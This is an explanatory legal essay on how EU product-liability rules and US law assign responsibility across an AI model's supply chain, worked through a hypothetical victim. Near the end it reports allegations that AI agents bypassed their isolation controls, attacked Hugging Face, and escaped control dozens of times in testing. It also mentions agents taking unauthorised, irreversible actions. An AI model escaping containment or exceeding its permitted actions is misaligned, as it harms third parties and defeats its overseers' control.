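
These roles come from the trade in physical goods. Nobody packs or stores M, and if a European company calls D's API directly, it is not obvious that anyone imports M. The representative's role fits better, because the definition covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer in specified tasks, and D's representative under the AI Act has one from D. If the definition is read literally, a firm that agreed to keep D's documents could owe Anna compensation for a fault in M. A court might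 read it more narrowly, but a cautious representative would ask D to cover the risk.

If Anna could find none of these companies in the EU, she could turn to a distributor. The distributor would have a month to name either a liable company in the EU or its own supplier, and would be liable itself if it named neither. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces, broadly those that lead consumers to think the marketplace is the seller.

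The Directive treats reseller R more strictly than the AI Act does if R sells access to M as "R-1". Under the Directive, anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name on it counts as its manufacturer.

| Company | Role under the Directive | Main obstacle for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| P | Manufacturer of the app | P may not have enough money |
| F | Manufacturer of a component | F may blame the design of P's app |
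| D | Manufacturer of a component | D may show that the fault arose after M left its control |
| D's EU representative | Authorised representative | M itself must be defective, and a court may read the role narrowly |
| R, if P's app uses "R-1" | Manufacturer of a component, because of the brand | Nobody may be able to find R |

### Who answers for F's changes?

D is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it put M on the market. If F held the weights and its fine-tuning removed a safeguard, D has a good case. Anna could argue that a safeguard F could remove so easily was defective from the start.

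D loses this defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that is still within D's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which D keeps as long as M runs on D's computers. The rule makes sense because D can repair what it controls, but it also means that a developer who publishes a model's weights, and so gives up control of the copies, faces less liability for faults that appear later.

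F could become a manufacturer by modifying M, even if a court did not treat it as one for developing its own version. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes on a manufacturer's liability. If product safety rules define a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, the modification must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must change or increase the danger.

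This test does not depend on compute. The Commission's non-binding one-third rule concerns who counts as a model's provider, though F might argue that it also supplies the definition missing here. F can also avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product F did not affect. That would be easy for a garage that fitted new seats to a car with faulty brakes, but harder for F, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model.

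### Getting the evidence

Anna cannot inspect the app's code, let alone M. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. An app that turns on a cooker in an empty kitchen may well count as an obvious malfunction. If Anna establishes a defect and her injury is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. In technically complex cases, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

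The disclosure order covers only evidence the defendant has. P cannot hand over test results that D never gave it, so Anna has a reason to sue D as well. P would find it harder than Anna to get D's records, because the Directive lets a defendant demand evidence from the claimant but not from its own supplier. P would have to rely on a contract or on another rule in national law. The presumption based on safety rules will also help claimants less until the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect.

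### Sharing the bill

Suppose Anna's losses come to €200,000 and the court holds P, F and D liable. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole sum from any of them, and she chooses P. The companies then divide the loss under national law. If a court assigns 20% to P, 50% to F and 30% to D, P can recover €100,000 from F and €60,000 from D, which leaves it paying €40,000.

If F is bankrupt, P and D have to cover its €100,000 share. If they split it in proportion to their own percentages, P would pay €80,000 in total and D would pay €120,000. Anna would still receive full compensation unless every liable company were insolvent or out of reach. In that case, the Directive allows member states to compensate victims from a special fund but does not require it.

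### Where the order of liability runs out

The Directive does not cover open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If P builds such software into its app, P is liable for it, rather than the volunteer who developed it. But if F is a hobbyist who publishes M-F for free, and Anna's neighbour downloads it and connects it to his cooker himself, no company has sold a finished product. Anna could then sue D only if M was already defective. Otherwise, she would have to sue the neighbour or F under ordinary negligence law.

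On the wording of the Directive, a distributor avoids liability by naming its own supplier, even if that supplier turns out to be a shell company abroad, so a victim can be left with no one able to pay. The time limits do more to help someone who cannot trace the chain. Anna has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and a company that is liable. But the claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 if an injury was slow to appear.

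Harm during testing is another gap in the Directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the EU market or into service there, so the Directive would not help the victim of a model that escaped from a laboratory in California. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents with AI agents have revived calls for such a law, including for harm before release. Members of the European Parliament disagree about AI liability rules. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member quoted in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

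### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

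Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law in October, and the new rules apply from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria will be late, since its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Private parties normally cannot sue each other under a directive until national law implements it, so a victim in Austria may have to rely on the old rules for now.

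Some differences between countries will remain. A manufacturer can ordinarily avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time was insufficient to discover the defect. D could well use this defence if M behaved in a way no known test would have revealed. Germany keeps the defence for most products, but Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, so Anna might win a case in Helsinki that she would lose in Munich.

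### How American courts divide the blame

The United States has no similar list of liable parties. Most of the law comes from the states and their courts. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and so caused the injury. Product liability claims focus on whether the product was defective. A component's maker is generally liable only if the component was defective or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into a defective product.

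In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of the chatbots her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. She also sued Google, a company further up the supply chain. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also allowed the argument that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either company was at fault.

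Another case covers the harm that the EU Directive leaves out. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, a US federal court in 2024 allowed a job applicant to pursue his claim that a seller of AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. On that theory, an American applicant could sue P as well as the employer. A claim against D would be harder to make, because D has no dealings with the employer.

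Developers and application companies may both argue that they could not have foreseen what a model would do. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the law requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Developers have already published cases of agents taking unauthorised and irreversible actions, so a company that uses an agent should know this can happen. This argument seems stronger for agents with broad access to other systems than for an obscure fault in a narrow product.

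### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

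The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and says it is tightening those controls. No court has ruled on the allegations.

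The suit, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, names the foundation, the company OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed defendants. Plaintiffs in California commonly include unnamed defendants so that they can add parties they identify later. The state does not have to decide at the outset which part of the organisation was responsible. It relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it can ask the court to change how OpenAI tests its models even though OpenAI had not sold the models involved.

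A victim would get little from this case. The state wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court also counted each misleading statement, or each person who received one. To recover damages, Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim.

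### What contracts can and cannot do

Companies in a chain try to settle in advance who will bear a loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. For example, F might agree to repay P for any claim that F's fine-tuning causes. D can use a disclaimer to tell its customers that it accepts no responsibility for M's answers. Use restrictions forbid certain applications, such as controlling appliances, and let D sue or cut off a customer who ignores them.

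These terms can be useful because they let P and D agree on who tests what and who insures which risk. Reed Smith advises companies to specify who must supply safety updates and to secure access to the information they would need in court. P should settle both before an accident, while D still wants its business.

Anna signed none of these contracts, and under the Directive no contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to her. D's ban on controlling appliances isn't decisive either, because a court assessing M would also consider M's reasonably foreseeable use, and D may have known that customers ignored the ban. D's better defence is that the fault lay in the design of P's app.

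The value of an indemnity also depends on whether the company that gave it can pay. If F promised to cover all of P's losses and then went bankrupt, P would still pay Anna and would have to claim the money from F alongside F's other creditors. A promise from R is worth even less if R gave a false name.

The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a fault in F's model has a 1% chance of causing €1 million of damage, and F could remove the fault for €1,000. The expected damage is €10,000, so the repair is worth making. But if F has only €25,000 to lose, its own expected loss is €250. F therefore saves money by leaving the fault in place, whatever indemnity it has signed.

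### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

The American scholar Guido Calabresi developed an influential argument in the economics of law that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party will then pay for a precaution whenever it costs less than the accidents it prevents.

Suppose a fault in M affects 100 application companies and causes an average of €5,000 of harm a year at each, or €500,000 in total. D can repair M for €100,000, while installing a filter at every company would cost €3,000 each, or €300,000 in total. D should pay because its repair is cheaper. If the fault instead comes from P's instructions, P should pay, because P can correct them for €1,000, while D would have to inspect all 100 products to find the fault.

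In theory, the companies could reach the same result by contract under any legal rule, since P could pay D to repair M. In practice, D may have thousands of customers who do not know about the fault. A court would also struggle to identify the cheapest preventer after an accident, when all the companies have reason to exaggerate their costs. Reed and colleagues propose a broader standard for regulation that could also guide courts. They would divide responsibility according to each company's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The organisation using the AI would still be primarily responsible.

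Under joint liability, Anna doesn't have to wait for the answer. She collects from a company she can find, and the companies, which know more about the chain than she does, argue over the shares among themselves. The risk of having to pay a bankrupt supplier's share also gives P a reason to avoid suppliers like R.

The drawback is that the richest company may pay for faults it could not have prevented. If D regularly had to pay damages for bankrupt customers, it might sell M only to large firms or raise its prices. D can reduce that risk by requiring customers to carry insurance, but not if it has published the weights and doesn't know who uses them. The Directive limits the problem by making D liable only for a defective component, so P's bankruptcy alone would not make D pay for a mistake in P's instructions.

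### Objections from open-source and small developers

Open-source developers object that they earn nothing from a model, cannot supervise its users and cannot recall it. The Directive largely exempts volunteers from liability and places it on the company that builds their work into a product. That company chose the model, makes money from it and can test it. The exemption is harder to justify for a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Under the Directive, free supply can still be part of a commercial activity, so such a company may be liable, but the courts will have to decide when free supply counts as commercial.

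Small developers have a different complaint, which is that one accident could ruin them. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce, points out that liability has no cap and predicts more lawsuits. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, pointed to the cost for manufacturers, especially component makers. F would be a component maker.

The Directive offers small software makers some relief. P can agree in its contract not to recover its losses from F if F was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market. F's size includes its partner and linked companies, so D could not get this protection by moving its fine-tuning into a tiny subsidiary. Anna can still sue F directly, even if P has made this agreement.

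Insurance would protect F better, since F would pay a yearly premium instead of risking ruin, and victims could be compensated. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that companies may be unable to manage or insure strict liability for AI agents unless somebody can trace who was responsible for an agent's actions. An insurer asked to cover F would need to know which model F started from, what F changed and who uses the result.
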